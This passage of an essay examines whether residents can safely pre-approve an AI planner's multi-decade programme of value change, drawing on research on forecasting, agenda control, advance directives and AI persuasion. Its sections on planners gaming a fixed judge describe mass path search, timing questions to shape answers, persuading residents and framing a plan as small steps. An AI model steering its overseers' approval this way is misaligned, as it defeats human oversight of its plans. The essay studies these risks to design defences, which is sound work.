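| Survival | How many people die from the treatments | Whether people who have changed this much are still the same people |
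| Reversibility | Whether surgeons can remove the implant | Whether people's earlier outlook would return with its removal |
| Freedom to leave | Whether people who leave keep their homes, income and rights | Whether anyone will still be capable of wanting to leave |

These checks are enough to reject the version of the programme in which the planner puts the first drug in the water supply. In that version, several thousand people die and the unenhanced lose their work, and Mara can object to both without imagining shared thought.

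The last column shows why the checks are less useful for approving a plan. Paul notes that some choices only seem reversible, because a person can undo the action but not the effect of the experience. Even whether the person survives the change is partly a question of values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and lose his ideals. He asks his wife to regard him as dead if that happens. The last treatment in the programme alters moral character, which people treat as especially central to who someone is, according to research by Strohminger and Nichols cited in the same entry.

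In *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You’re Expecting*, Sharadin argues that outside facts can reveal more than this, because what an experience is like depends on the person and on facts about the experience that people can learn beforehand. A prospective parent can learn how little new parents sleep, and most adults already know how exhaustion feels. But Mara knows of no familiar feeling that goes with shared thought. Two programmes could have the same death rate and the same exits while one led to deep companionship and the other to blank contentment, and she could not tell them apart by the structural checks.

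### Predicting future tastes from present ones

Experiments on much smaller changes suggest that people foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how far. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, describe this with a simple formula:

predicted value = (1 − α) × true future value + α × present value.

If α is 0, the forecast is perfect, and if it is 1, the person assumes that their tastes will not change. Suppose Mara would score a day of shared thought at −6 now and at +10 in year thirty. With an α of 0.4, she would predict that her later self will score it at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−6) = +3.6. She would expect to enjoy it, but much less than she will.

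Their evidence includes an experiment reported in *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998). Office workers in Amsterdam chose a snack to receive a week later, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when they would probably be hungry. For late-afternoon delivery, 78% of those who were hungry when they chose picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 56% of those who were not. For delivery after lunch, the figures were 42% and 26%. People allowed for their future hunger, but their present hunger also affected the choice, even though it was irrelevant.

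Field studies have found similar effects with real purchases. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, studied orders for cold-weather clothing and equipment. Customers were about 4% more likely to return an item if the temperature was 30°F lower on the day they ordered it. Their estimates of α ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.5. Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, used records of more than 40 million vehicle sales. Weather 20°F warmer than usual raised the share of convertibles among cars sold by about 8.5%, though a car lasts through many winters. They could not fully separate projection bias from salience, since a sunny day may draw attention to convertibles.

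These buyers had lived through plenty of winters and summers, so they knew what both were like. If the current weather can distort a choice about something so familiar, Mara's present life will probably distort her picture of year thirty.

Projection bias is an error in predicting how much later people will enjoy their lives. It gives Mara a reason to reconsider if she refused because she thought they would be miserable. But if she refused because she thinks parents should love their own children best, and would still refuse knowing that later people will score their days at +10, correcting the forecast gives her no reason to reconsider.

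### How much people expect to change

In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about changes in their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people reported more past change than people ten years younger predicted for the same decade of life. In a smaller study of 170 adults, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see today the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

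If people underestimate how much they will change, the residents of year zero may also underestimate how far their values would drift without the programme. They would then compare the programme with an alternative future that resembles the present too closely.

The method has some weaknesses. Most of the comparisons are between one group's predictions and another group's memories, which may exaggerate past change. Quoidbach and colleagues also checked their personality results against an American panel whose members had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. The panel members had changed more than people in the new study predicted, but they had answered a different questionnaire, and two sittings of any test will differ partly by chance. Keswani and colleagues' participants contradicted some of their own answers within two weeks.

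The personality and values studies may also overstate the error for a statistical reason. Suppose someone scores 4 on a scale of how much she values tradition, and is equally likely to score 3 or 5 in ten years. Her best single prediction is 4, so she appears to expect no change, although she is certain to move by 1. A large group of such people would appear to suffer from the illusion even though each had forecast as well as possible. This objection has less force against the concert study, because someone who expects her taste to move in an unknown direction should still pay less for a ticket.

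### Forecasts of illness and reports from patients

Serious illness and disability are a closer comparison to the endpoint of a path, because they can change most of a person's day and some of their priorities. People who have not had a condition usually rate life with it lower than patients do. *Whose Quality of Life?* (Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson, 2003) discusses ratings on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. The public rated life on kidney dialysis at 0.39, while patients rated it at 0.56. For life with a colostomy, in which the bowel empties into a bag outside the body, people without one gave 0.80 and patients gave 0.92.

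One explanation is that healthy people do not foresee how well patients adapt. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues tested this in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), which compared 49 dialysis patients with 49 matched healthy people. Participants reported their mood on a handheld computer several times a day for a week. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were less happy, whereas healthy people predicted that they would be much less happy on dialysis. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference, but asking people about their current mood avoids some of the problems of asking how good their life is overall.

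Other results make it harder to conclude that patients are simply right. Lucas (2007), in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, followed 679 people in Germany and 272 in Britain from before they became disabled until several years afterwards. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the sample and the severity of the disability, and recovered little. Because Lucas compared people's answers with their own earlier ones, his results are better evidence about lasting loss than a comparison of patients with other people. People may also use a scale differently after an illness, so a patient who calls her health "good" might mean good for someone on dialysis.

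In *Misremembering Colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) asked people with a colostomy, people who used to have one, and members of the public how much of a ten-year life with a colostomy they would give up to live without one. Current patients would give up about 19 months on average. Former patients would give up about 43, almost the same as the public's 44.

Former patients have had the experience, so a lack of it cannot explain why they agree with the public. They may have forgotten how well they coped, as the question mark in the title suggests, or their priorities may have changed back once they recovered. If people in the enhancement programme tried the implant for a year and then had it removed, they might similarly return to their old opinion of it. It would be hard to tell whether they had forgotten the experience or were judging it correctly by their original values.

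### Preferred plans and helpful plans

People can also misjudge a plan even when they themselves will not change. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) asked 126 people to answer maths and trivia questions using step-by-step plans written by AI models. Each of the 300 questions had two plans. Before starting a question, users saw both plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately. The system then gave them one of the two at random, one step at a time, with a calculator or a web search tool and a limit of 180 seconds.

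Balepur and colleagues collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan. They combined accuracy and speed into one measure of how helpful each plan was, adjusting for the skill of the people who used it. They then checked how often various judges had picked the more helpful of two plans, which guessing would do half the time.

| Judge | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of users | 52.0% | 55.7% |
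| GPT-4o, asked which plan would help users more | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models, which score answers during AI training | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| GPT-4o agent, by how well it did with each plan | 57.3% | 62.7% |

Personal differences don't explain the poor results. Users were about as fast and accurate with the plan they had preferred as with the one they had rejected, so they did not know which plan would help them personally.

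Users generally preferred plans with fewer and shorter steps, but this predicted their choices better than it predicted success. Balepur and colleagues read all 129 cases in which most users preferred the less helpful plan. Some of those plans had flaws that appeared only in use. One used a single search to find the home country of a cricket team's sport, which led a user to an irrelevant page. The rejected plan split the task into two searches, and everyone who used it succeeded. Other plans appealed to users because the method was familiar. For a question about basketball scores, most users preferred the plan that added up the season's points and then divided by the number of games. Only 30% of those who used that plan got the answer right the first time, compared with 100% of those who used the plan that worked game by game.

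Users wanted the same thing before and after the task, and the plans contained all their steps. Mainly, they lacked the experience of carrying them out. Even so, their choices were barely better than chance. An AI stand-in would not have helped much, and neither would an AI that tried both plans first. (The models in the study are old by now, and newer ones may predict users better.)

The percentages probably understate people's ability somewhat. Each plan had only about seven attempts on average, so the measure of which plan was more helpful is quite noisy, and even a perfect judge would sometimes disagree with it. Users in the study also had to choose between two plausible plans, whereas someone approving a plan up front has to judge whether it is better than nothing, which may be easier. Most of the AI plans did improve on having none, and only seven users failed the attention checks,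 some of which included a plainly incorrect plan. So people may be able to reject a bad plan even if they cannot pick the better of two decent ones, which would favour approval over a search for the best path.

### Beyond the range of the experiments

All of these studies concern lives that somebody has already lived. Researchers could check forecasts about dialysis by asking dialysis patients, and they could check a maths plan within three minutes, but nobody can yet check a forecast about thirty years of shared thought. The tendency to picture future people as too much like present ones seems likely to extend to such cases, since hungry office workers showed it over a single week. But an α of 0.4 for winter coats cannot be used to estimate the size of the error for a new sense.

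A city could not reliably correct for the bias by giving every unfamiliar endpoint a few extra points, because people misjudge plans in both directions. Healthy people are too pessimistic about dialysis, while users of the AI plans were too confident in short and familiar ones. The bonus would also raise the score of blank contentment as much as that of deep companionship.

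## What a planner can still steer

A fixed judge stops a planner from using early stages to win approval for later ones. But the planner still writes the proposals. It may also decide how many paths to search, when to ask for a verdict and how to describe the path, and each of these gives it some influence over what passes.

### One offer, take it or leave it

School officials in Oregon used to have a similar kind of power. They proposed a yearly budget, and if it went above a legal limit, residents could only vote yes or no. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled an official who wants to spend as much as possible. Suppose a typical voter would like the schools to spend 100, and dislikes a shortfall as much as an equal excess. If a refusal would leave spending at 80, the voter will accept anything up to 120, so the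 official proposes 120 and never offers 100. Likewise, the official can get 160 if a refusal would leave spending at 40, and 200 if it would leave nothing.

In each case the approved budget leaves the voter no better off than a refusal would have. Voters can therefore gain if officials are allowed to impose some tax without a vote. A guaranteed budget of 60 would lower the proposal from 200 to 140.

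If a single planner writes every proposal, it can pick its favourite among all the paths that the residents of year zero would approve. The worse the residents' prospects without a programme, the more paths they would approve, so it matters who forecasts those prospects.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, tested the model on 111 Oregon school districts. They estimated that schools needed about $211 per student to operate. Officials proposed budgets 14.3% higher where a refusal seemed to leave a district just short of that amount than where it seemed to leave just enough, though the data would fit anything from about 4% to 25%. Voters also behaved as if state aid, which averaged $229 per student, did not exist. This made refusal look more dangerous than it was and raised proposals by roughly 30%.

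Officials could also hold another vote after a budget was rejected. Voters in 42 districts rejected the first proposal, but all 42 had passed a budget by the fourth vote. In 19 of them, officials had put forward the same budget or a slightly larger one for the second vote. Ladha and colleagues suspect that turnout rose and that some people changed their vote as closure approached. A planner allowed to resubmit its plan could likewise win approval without improving it. This is a good reason to cap the number of attempts, as Yudkowsky would for the Last Judge.

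A single vote constrains a proposer more than a series of votes. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a proposer who can make a new proposal after each vote, based on what the voters have just accepted. If policies can vary in enough ways, she gets her favourite outcome from any starting point, even when the voters foresee what she will do. With a single vote, she can get only what the voters prefer to the fallback.

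A proposer also has less power if he doesn't know what the person with the veto will accept. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) shows that his best choice may then be to offer her a wide menu, and that she often gets exactly what she wants. The residents of year zero probably can't rely on this. A planner that can forecast thirty years of changing values can presumably forecast a vote, and it doesn't have to guess if it can consult the residents' stand-ins beforehand.

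The obvious remedy is to have several planners. In the standard theory that Romer and Rosenthal start from, candidates who compete for votes end up offering what the median voter wants. Drexler's diverse planning models would play the same role as those candidates. In the earlier example with programmes worth 52, 70 and 90 points, a rival trying to get its own plan chosen would answer the 52-point programme with the 70-point one, and the first planner would then have to offer the 90-point one.

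However, this works only if the planners compete. Several copies of one model may all prefer the programme worth 52. Drexler argues for his arrangement but reports no test of it. The Oregon results show the harm a monopoly does, but they don't show whether having several AI planners would prevent it.

### The best-looking of a thousand paths

Choosing among many plans creates a statistical problem, because a plan can win by being good or by being the one the judge overrates most.

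Suppose all the candidate paths are equally good by V0, and the judge's score for each is wrong by a random amount. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The score of a path picked at random is correct on average, but the highest score among many is too high:

| Number of candidate paths | Average error in the highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5σ |
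| 100 | 2.5σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ |

About one error in 1,000 exceeds 3.1σ, and about one in a million exceeds 4.75σ, so a large enough set of paths will probably contain one that the judge overrates by at least that much.

For example, suppose σ is 5 points and every path is 10 points worse than having no programme. A single path passes only if the judge overrates it by more than 10 points, or 2σ, which happens about 2.3% of the time. Among 1,000 paths, about 23 will pass, and the highest-scoring one will score around −10 + 16 = +6. By submitting that path, a planner can get a bad programme approved without intending to or knowing what the judge gets wrong.

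The planner gains less and less from searching harder. Going from 1,000 candidates to a million adds only about 1.6σ. A better judge therefore helps the residents more than limiting the search does. If σ were half as large, the judge would overrate the best-looking of a million paths by less than the original judge overrates the best-looking of 1,000.

Paths differ in real quality, so part of the winner's high score reflects real value. If true values vary as much as the errors do, the best-looking of 1,000 paths appears to beat the average path by 4.6σ and really beats it by 2.3σ. Choosing from many paths is then still much better than picking one at random, although the winner will be worse than it looked. The real part of the score shrinks if the errors are larger than the differences in true value. That seems likely for decent plans, because Balepur and colleagues' users picked the more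 helpful of two plans barely more often than chance.

A longer path gives the planner more errors to choose from. Suppose it has ten versions of each stage, the judge's error about each version has a standard deviation of s, and the errors for different stages add up. If the planner always picks the version that looks best to the judge, it gains about 1.54s of undeserved credit per stage, or 4.6s over three stages and 15.4s over ten. The errors in a randomly chosen ten-stage path would partly cancel, typically leaving a total of about √10 × s, or 3.2s. Later stages may also have a larger s, since nobody in year zero has lived through anything like them.

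The calculation assumes independent errors, but some errors will be shared. If the residents overrate shared thought in general, they overrate every path that includes it by the same amount, so the planner can gain from this error only by choosing one of those paths over a path without shared thought.

One remedy is to have a second judge score only the winning path. If the second judge is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated to the first judge's, the path worth −10 has a 2.3% chance of passing again. But two residents of the same city will share many of their errors, and so will two stand-ins built from the same model.

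Rival critics are supposed to reduce the errors themselves. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by having two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Before reading a debate, 41.3% of human judges picked the true claim, and afterwards 57.6% did. When a single AI adviser argued for one claim and answered the judge's questions, accuracy did not improve (51% before and 49% after).

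This supports having a critic as well as an advocate, but the judges were still wrong more than four times in ten. The researchers also tested whether a debate on one claim helped people judge a related one. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant. That is a concern for a thirty-year plan, because critics can't debate every detail.

Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, possibly by chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which AI critics helped people find flaws but sometimes invented problems. It also cites a comparison of four oversight games, including debate, in which overseers succeeded less often in every game as the system they oversaw grew stronger.

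Carro and colleagues' questions all had right answers. Critics could show Mara that the plan understates how many people the implant kills, but neither side could prove to her how much her partiality towards her son is worth.

### Reaching the judge before the vote

A fixed judge protects people only if the planner cannot affect V0 before the vote, the first of the four conditions. A planner that decides when to ask has an incentive to break this condition. Armstrong (2015) explains the incentive in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* with an imaginary agent that learns its values by asking people. The agent is split evenly between valuing cakes and valuing deaths, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can ask for guidance first, but it already predicts the answer will be "cake".

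If the agent asks, it will value only cakes and will bake one, for a score of 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided and causes three deaths, which it scores at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking would be worth 1.5, so it would go to some trouble to get an answer.

Armstrong's agent influences its own future values, whereas the planner in the city needs the residents' permission. But in both cases other people's answers determine what the system will do next, and the system can foresee those answers. As Armstrong points out, the system could influence the answers just by choosing when and how to ask. People react differently to diverting a train so that it crushes one person than to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally similar. Residents might also be more willing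 to approve a treatment for grief in a year when many of them are grieving.

Armstrong proposes a rule to remove the incentive:

E(P(C(u) | a)) = P(C(u)).

Here C(u) means that the values u are the correct ones, and a is anything the agent might do. Asking may move the agent's estimate from 50% to 0% or 100%, but only if the agent considers both equally likely beforehand. An agent that can predict the answer "cake" must already value cakes, so it gains nothing by not asking. The rule must also hold given any fact the agent could learn. Otherwise the agent might still avoid hearing, for instance, that the right option is whichever is harder. Armstrong did not know how to build such an agent and thought the rule might be too strong to be useful.

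He also describes a way to make an agent indifferent to changes in its values by compensating for them. Suppose the agent expects to score 70 with its present values and 90 if somebody changes them. After a change, the designers' formula subtracts 90 and adds 70, so the agent expects 70 either way. A planner built on the same principle would have no reason to win the residents over before the vote. But it would have no reason to protect their values either, and might still change them as a side effect.

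Current AI systems are very good at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI model. A comparison group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

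| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | Lead of the AI models over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. If the 48% rate carried over to the enhancement programme and no supporters changed their minds, a city that began 60% against could end up about 69% in favour (40 + 0.48 × 60). In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI model raised the average gift by 21.3p, compared with 6.6p for talking to a professional canvasser.

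These results don't show that an AI could talk Mara out of putting her son first. An opinion about a policy is probably easier to change than a core value, and the participants had chosen to take part in online surveys. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that most research of this kind concerns public policy and uses participants in the United States and Britain. It also reports that studies conflict on whether messages tailored to the individual work better.

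The suggested defence is to take an early snapshot of people's values, or build their stand-ins, before the planner has any contact with them. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up gives some indirect support for keeping the planner away from the judge. When they surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to an AI model had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. So if a planner had spoken to each resident once, a year without further contact before the vote would probably undo most of the effect.

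Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations have a more lasting effect, and residents who consult the planner every day would have many of them. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots each week, so it may be too late to record the values of a population that no AI system has influenced.

### Ten true statements with a false total

A planner that has never spoken to the residents can still influence them by how it describes the path. The ten-stage drift example scores −80 by the initial values. Suppose the planner describes it in ten paragraphs, each comparing one stage with the stage before, and truthfully reports a gain of 2 and a shift of 1 in each. A reader who scores each paragraph at 2 − 1 and adds up the scores gets +10 and approves. She has carried out stepwise approval in her head, which brings back the problem that up-front approval was meant to solve.

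Stand-ins also seem vulnerable to presentation. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, found that AI models changed their medical decisions in response to a doctor's claimed authority, the number of doctors involved and repeated pressure. A plausible opinion fabricated to support a wrong answer could lead the models to abandon a correct one.

A fixed format would take some of these choices away from the planner. The rules could limit each proposal's length, require it to compare every stage with year zero, and assign the summary to someone else. Carro and colleagues took similar precautions in their debates. They told both sides to keep each turn within 100 words and had them argue simultaneously, since earlier work suggested that judges may favour whoever speaks second. They also ran every debate in both orders.

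The best evidence for a limit on length comes from Hackenburg and colleagues. When they limited an AI model to about 55 words per message and to human reply speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. So the limit removed an advantage that had little to do with accuracy.

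But the limited model still moved people by nearly 10 points, about as much as the coached debaters did. People also felt they had learned less from it. A thirty-year plan in a few hundred words would be less persuasive, but it would leave out much of what Mara needs to know. A poorly informed judge makes larger errors, so the planner has more to gain from its choice of path.

A city could borrow the idea of running everything in both orders. It could describe the path stage by stage to half the residents, begin with year thirty for the other half, and reject any path that only one half approves.

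## Whether present values should bind people who come later

Suppose Mara refuses the enhancement programme without making any mistake. She understands every stage, and the planner has neither misled her nor tried to change her mind. The residents of year thirty would have accepted it. Neither side has the facts wrong, so giving her answer priority over theirs needs a justification other than better knowledge.

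### A Russian nobleman and his wife

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young Russian socialist who intends to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. In case his ideals fade first, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that nobody can revoke without his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse, even if he changes his mind, and to regard him as dead if he loses his ideals. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

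Usually, the person who received a promise can release the person who made it, and Parfit thinks no wording can prevent this. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Clouded judgement is an exception. Someone who has promised never to give a friend cigarettes need not give in when the friend begs, because the friend is begging out of addiction. But the Russian's judgement is clear. His wife can consider herself bound only if she thinks she made her promise to someone else, a young man who in some sense no longer exists and so cannot release her.

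Parfit thinks she could reasonably believe this. On his view, what matters in a person's survival is psychological links, such as memories, intentions and character, which can weaken over time. When these links are very weak, people may naturally speak of an earlier and a later self. Parfit compares this to dividing a nation's history into periods and accepts that no fixed rule determines where a new self begins.

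If the wife is right, people who carry out the programme might owe a similar loyalty to the residents of year zero. But *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) points out that the argument also works against the young man. Either the middle-aged husband is someone else, in which case the estates are his and the young man has signed away another person's inheritance, or he is the same person and can release his wife from her promise. Parfit himself sees some force in the objection that people can commit only their present selves.

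Beck adds that the wife will have changed too. After about twenty years, her promise binds her less, for the same reason that her husband's earlier wishes no longer bind him. The city would have the same problem, because the people enforcing the year-zero decision in year twenty will have had the drug and the implant. The husband keeps many of his memories and much of his character, so he may keep some right to release her. Beck thinks nobody can tell whether that right cancels what remains of her obligation.

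I find Beck's objection about the inheritance hard to answer.

It is harder still for a city, where many residents in year thirty will have been born after the vote and so have no earlier self who took part in it.

### Earlier wishes in dementia

*Autonomy and the Demented Self* (Dworkin, 1986) considers a competent person who signs a document refusing life-prolonging treatment if she ever becomes permanently demented. Years later she has dementia and pleads for the treatment. Whether her earlier decision should count depends on why people's decisions about their own lives deserve respect.

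One possible reason to respect people's autonomy is that they usually know best what is good for them. This reason gives little weight to an advance directive about how someone's life should end, because people are poor judges of circumstances they have never been in. Dworkin prefers another reason, since people also have a right to do things they themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking. He thinks autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own convictions. Deciding how one's life should end is part of shaping it, so on this view the directive does count.

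Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one.

| When he needs the blood, the Witness | Respect for his autonomy requires doctors to |
|---|---|
| Asks for it in his right mind | Give it |
| Asks for it in his right mind, but will certainly be appalled tomorrow | Give it |
| Asks for it while temporarily deranged, and will be appalled when he recovers | Withhold it |

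The difference between the last two cases depends on whether he was still in charge of his life when he changed his mind. Regret cannot explain it, because he will regret the transfusion in both. Dworkin concludes that the demented patient's autonomy requires doctors to refuse her pleas. He admits that this is austere, and that the doctors may have other good reasons to treat her.

This argument does not help Mara. The residents of year thirty have twice the working memory and can still run their lives, so by Dworkin's test they were competent when they changed their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a broader version, in which the earlier self may govern the later one because it has superior capacities. In an enhancement programme, the later self would have the superior capacities, so this version would give it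 the authority. Dworkin's argument would favour the values of year zero only if the treatments had destroyed people's ability to live by their own convictions, for instance by making them content with anything.

Dworkin also requires that the patient actually made a decision that anticipated the circumstances. Evidence that a refusal would fit her habits and character is not enough, although it may help others judge what is good for her. By this standard, a stand-in's prediction that Mara would refuse lacks the authority of Mara's own refusal.

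### The patient who is alive now

*Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995) argues, against Dworkin, that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death if patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who identified with her intellect and asked not to be kept alive with dementia. She now has dementia, but she doesn't mind losing her intellect, and she likes gardening and music. A decision about her treatment can affect only the rest of her life.

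Dresser (2004), in *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients*, warns that healthy people who make treatment decisions for these patients may rate their lives too low, as they perhaps did with dialysis. Her slides for *Advance Care Planning* also list possible discrimination against the later self among the problems with dementia directives. Franklin-Hall (2024) observes in *Remaining True to Ourselves* that people do not ordinarily consult what someone used to care about when deciding what is best for that person.

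A weak connection between a person's earlier and later selves can also reduce the earlier self's authority. Parfit used weak connection to explain why the husband could not release his wife from her promise, but *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that a directive loses authority as the patient's connection to the person who wrote it weakens.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between Dworkin and Dresser. As the Stanford entry explains, she thinks present values should guide a patient's care as long as the patient still values anything, even if the patient is too confused to act on those values without help. A woman who once prized independence most may now care mostly about her family, which gives her a strong interest in staying alive.

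These philosophers disagree about patients with dementia, but none of their arguments supports giving an earlier self authority over a later self who can still think clearly and act on their values.

### Binding oneself against a known illness

Psychiatry has a practical counterpart to the Russian's document. In a *self-binding directive*, a person instructs clinicians to overrule his or her own refusal of treatment during a future severe episode of mental illness. The Netherlands and some other jurisdictions in Europe, North America and Australasia now provide for such directives in law.

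Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a British online survey from late 2017. The survey asked whether a person's advance care plan should still apply if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness. Of 932 people with bipolar disorder, 77% thought this was a good idea, 10% did not, and 13% were undecided. The team then studied the reasons 565 of them gave.

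| Reason or concern | In favour (463 people) | Undecided (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts their thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| Their thinking when ill is still valid | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Practical problems in writing or applying a directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |
| Harm to rights, autonomy or self-respect | under 1% | 19% | 40% |

The 77% is probably a poor estimate for people with bipolar disorder in general. Only 5.6% of the 20,134 people on the charity's mailing list completed a questionnaire, a figure that includes carers. The question also began with the statement that some people think such a statement is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. The reasons respondents gave are more informative than the percentage. Most supporters believed that illness takes away their ability to decide, which is close to Dworkin's condition. One opponent wrote that they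 enjoyed mania and were productive during it, but expected a psychiatrist to press for a directive that covered it anyway.

Most supporters knew the state they wanted protection from. Among the 565, 62% had been in hospital for their mental health, and 34% had experienced involuntary detention. Their episodes also end, and afterwards they can judge whether the directive helped and rewrite it. By contrast, people who approve a path of change in year zero have not lived in year thirty, and the people living then will not periodically return to their old values and describe what the change was like.

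Researchers disagree about when a directive should take effect. Gergel and colleagues say the most controversial version is one that would apply even if the person can still make decisions. A plan that bound competent residents in year thirty to wishes expressed in year zero would be of this type.

Later research has not settled how well self-binding directives work. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the reasons for and against them given in 50 articles. According to King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self-binding directives*, the researchers still want pilot projects that assess people's capacity to decide, help them write the directives, and include independent review.

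### What a judge in 1770 would have vetoed

If an English landowner in 1770 could have seen the whole path of change to the present, including the end of slavery, votes for women and marriage between men, he would probably have vetoed it. Most people now would consider that a terrible mistake. Nothing suggests that values have become reliable since then, so someone who judges future changes by present values may make the same kind of mistake.

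This objection also defeats the simplest argument for Mara's authority, which is that people may bind those who come later merely because they came first. The landowner came before Mara, so by that argument the landowner had the same right over her, and she would have no authority of her own.

People today may approve of the changes partly because the changes shaped their values, just as the residents of year thirty would approve of the programme. The descendants of a conquered people may likewise come to share the conquerors' values, and that doesn't show that their ancestors would have reached those values by reflection. But the enslaved people of 1770 didn't need any later values to object to slavery. Their values were present values too, and a procedure that asked only landowners would have left them out. Part of the landowner's mistake therefore comes from who was asked. A wider vote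 would have reduced that mistake but not removed the objection, since very few people of any kind in 1770 would have supported marriage between men.

How much the objection matters depends on what the planner is likely to propose. Suppose a good path is worth +10 and a bad one −10, by whatever moral standard is correct, and a rejected path counts as 0. The initial judge blocks nine in ten bad paths but also six in ten good ones, because they look strange. If 80% of proposals are good, accepting all of them is worth 8 − 2 = +6 on average, and the judge's veto halves that to 3.2 − 0.2 = +3. If only 20% are good, accepting everything is worth −6 on average, and the veto raises that to 0. In this example, the veto raises the average whenever fewer than 60% of proposals are good.

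History may give some idea of how often unplanned changes of values turn out well. It is much weaker evidence about the paths a planner would choose, particularly if the planner has aims of its own.

### Changes that are wrong however welcome they become

Armstrong gave his later values no credit merely for growing out of his present ones, since torture could also have produced them. By the same reasoning, the residents' values in year zero deserve no credit merely for having a history, since employers, governments and advertisers helped to form them, often for their own purposes. To tell a good change from torture, one has to look at how the change came about.

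In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Legitimacy depends on the process of change, not on whether the new values are better. Ammann's provisional criterion is how far people direct the change themselves and can still slow, stop or redirect it.

In one of Ammann's examples, a man suspects he is missing something in jazz, spends weeks listening to it and going to concerts, and comes to love it. A woman comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, and both may be glad of it, but only the first change seems acceptable. A third listener picks up the taste from a recommendation system, a case Ammann finds ambiguous.

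This is a reason to discount the gratitude felt in year thirty without claiming that Mara's values are better. It also gives the landowner no right to stop people from arguing against slavery, however much he dislikes where their arguments lead.

The enhancement programme is a hard test for the criterion. In its gentler version, every adult chooses each treatment and can stop at any time, so the programme seems to pass. But it would also pass if the planner had used sequencing manipulation to remove the residents' wish to stop, because they would still be able to. To rule this out, the criterion would need to include whether someone else foresaw and arranged the whole series. People who know where the path leads before they start have much more control over their own change, so approval in advance may be part of what makes such a change legitimate.

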